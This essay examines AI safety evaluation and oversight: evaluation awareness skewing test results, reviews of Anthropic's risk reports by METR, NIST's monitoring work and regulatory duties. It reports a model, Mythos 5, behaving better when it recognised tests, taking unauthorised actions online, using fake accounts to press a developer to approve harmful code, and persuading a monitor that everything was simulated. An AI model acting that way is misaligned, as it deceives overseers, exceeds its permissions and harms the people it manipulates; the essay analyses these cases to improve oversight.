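Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they recognise a test, in which case even a well-designed test can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 10% of those it treats as real. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.9%. Running more tests will make that figure more precise but will not bring it closer to 10%.

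Tests can also overstate a risk. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after they had correctly described their surroundings as simulated in their reasoning, so they might be more careful with real systems. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 had described the real internet as simulated too. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

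Test results can therefore improve for reasons that are hard to separate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported its own incident with Mythos 5 in August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

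Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better in tests, but disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Better training should also improve behaviour outside the test, but awareness of being tested might not, and the score alone is not enough to tell which was the cause.

### What Anthropic's evidence could not rule out

Some developers now publish safety arguments that explain, claim by claim, why they consider the risk from their models acceptable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made such an argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models' own harmful actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the argument with an internal review and another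 by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes eight main claims about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. A benchmark score comes with no such list, so an outsider would not know which assumptions to question.

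Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

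The disagreement about why the risk was low matters more than the agreement that it was low. If safeguards kept the risk low, they might also work for the next model, but if the model's limited ability was the reason, the next model could be dangerous, and by METR's assessment Anthropic might not notice.

Safety arguments often rely on several layers of protection. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. In the Mythos 5 incident the failures were related. Anthropic's AI monitor, which reviews models' work afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A developer that tested each safeguard separately could easily miss that their failures were related.

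### Looking for risks outside the tests

Incident reports can reveal risks that nobody thought to test for, provided someone notices the incident. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that included the fourth break-in, from January. Staff found these records in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those more closely and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

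Few companies will search this thoroughly unless they have to, and those that do will probably report more incidents. Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare companies, and using them as a safety score would reward companies that searched less thoroughly.

Monitoring models in use covers situations that test designers did not foresee. NIST treats monitoring as a broad field, ranging from incident tracking to field studies. In 2025, CAISI held three workshops with practitioners to find out what makes it difficult. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), proposes categories of monitoring, sets out gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

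Those calls suggest that the field still has no equivalent of the European car rules, under which every vehicle records one agreed quantity in the same way. A meter can record how many litres of fuel a car uses, but to identify the wrong medical answers in a log of conversations, someone has to check the answers or find out what happened to the patients.

Independent evaluators can see evidence that a company would not publish, but their access varies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The October review used only Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

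METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November, on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had concluded in August that catastrophic risks from this were low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside review can therefore change how the evidence is understood even when it supports the main conclusion.

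The public still cannot check most of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The list helps, but readers have to trust METR's judgement in a way they don't have to trust NIST's when NIST publishes a scoring formula and an error rate.

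METR is also investigating the four break-ins. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to records and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

### Should narrow tests come first?

Defenders of narrow tests can reply that a risk must be measured before anyone can compare models on it or enforce limits on it. A regulator that tells companies to be careful cannot easily prove that one of them was careless. A buyer cannot choose the safer of two models without a common measure. On this view, institutes should develop a narrow test for each risk in turn, and regulators should wait for the tests before they act.

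There are good reasons to improve the tests. Anthropic might have released the other version of Mythos 5 if its alignment tests had been precise enough to show a clear difference. After the incidents, it added three new simulated scenarios to its standard testing before release. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety test report how closely its scores follow general ability, and that designers look for safety properties that do not simply improve with that ability.

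The argument for waiting is weaker. Anthropic knew what to put in its new scenarios because people had investigated real failures. If incident reports and outside investigations had to wait for tests, test designers would know less about what to look for. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that a narrow test needs a separate audit as soon as developers start training for it.

Regulators can enforce some duties without measuring the risk itself. An inspector can check whether a company reported a serious incident on time, gave evaluators the records they requested and stated which risks it had not tested. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of models above its compute threshold to report serious incidents.

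Companies could meet such duties in form only, for instance by listing many vague limitations. Inspectors would therefore need enough expertise to judge whether a stated limitation is important, and enough access to look for any the company left out.
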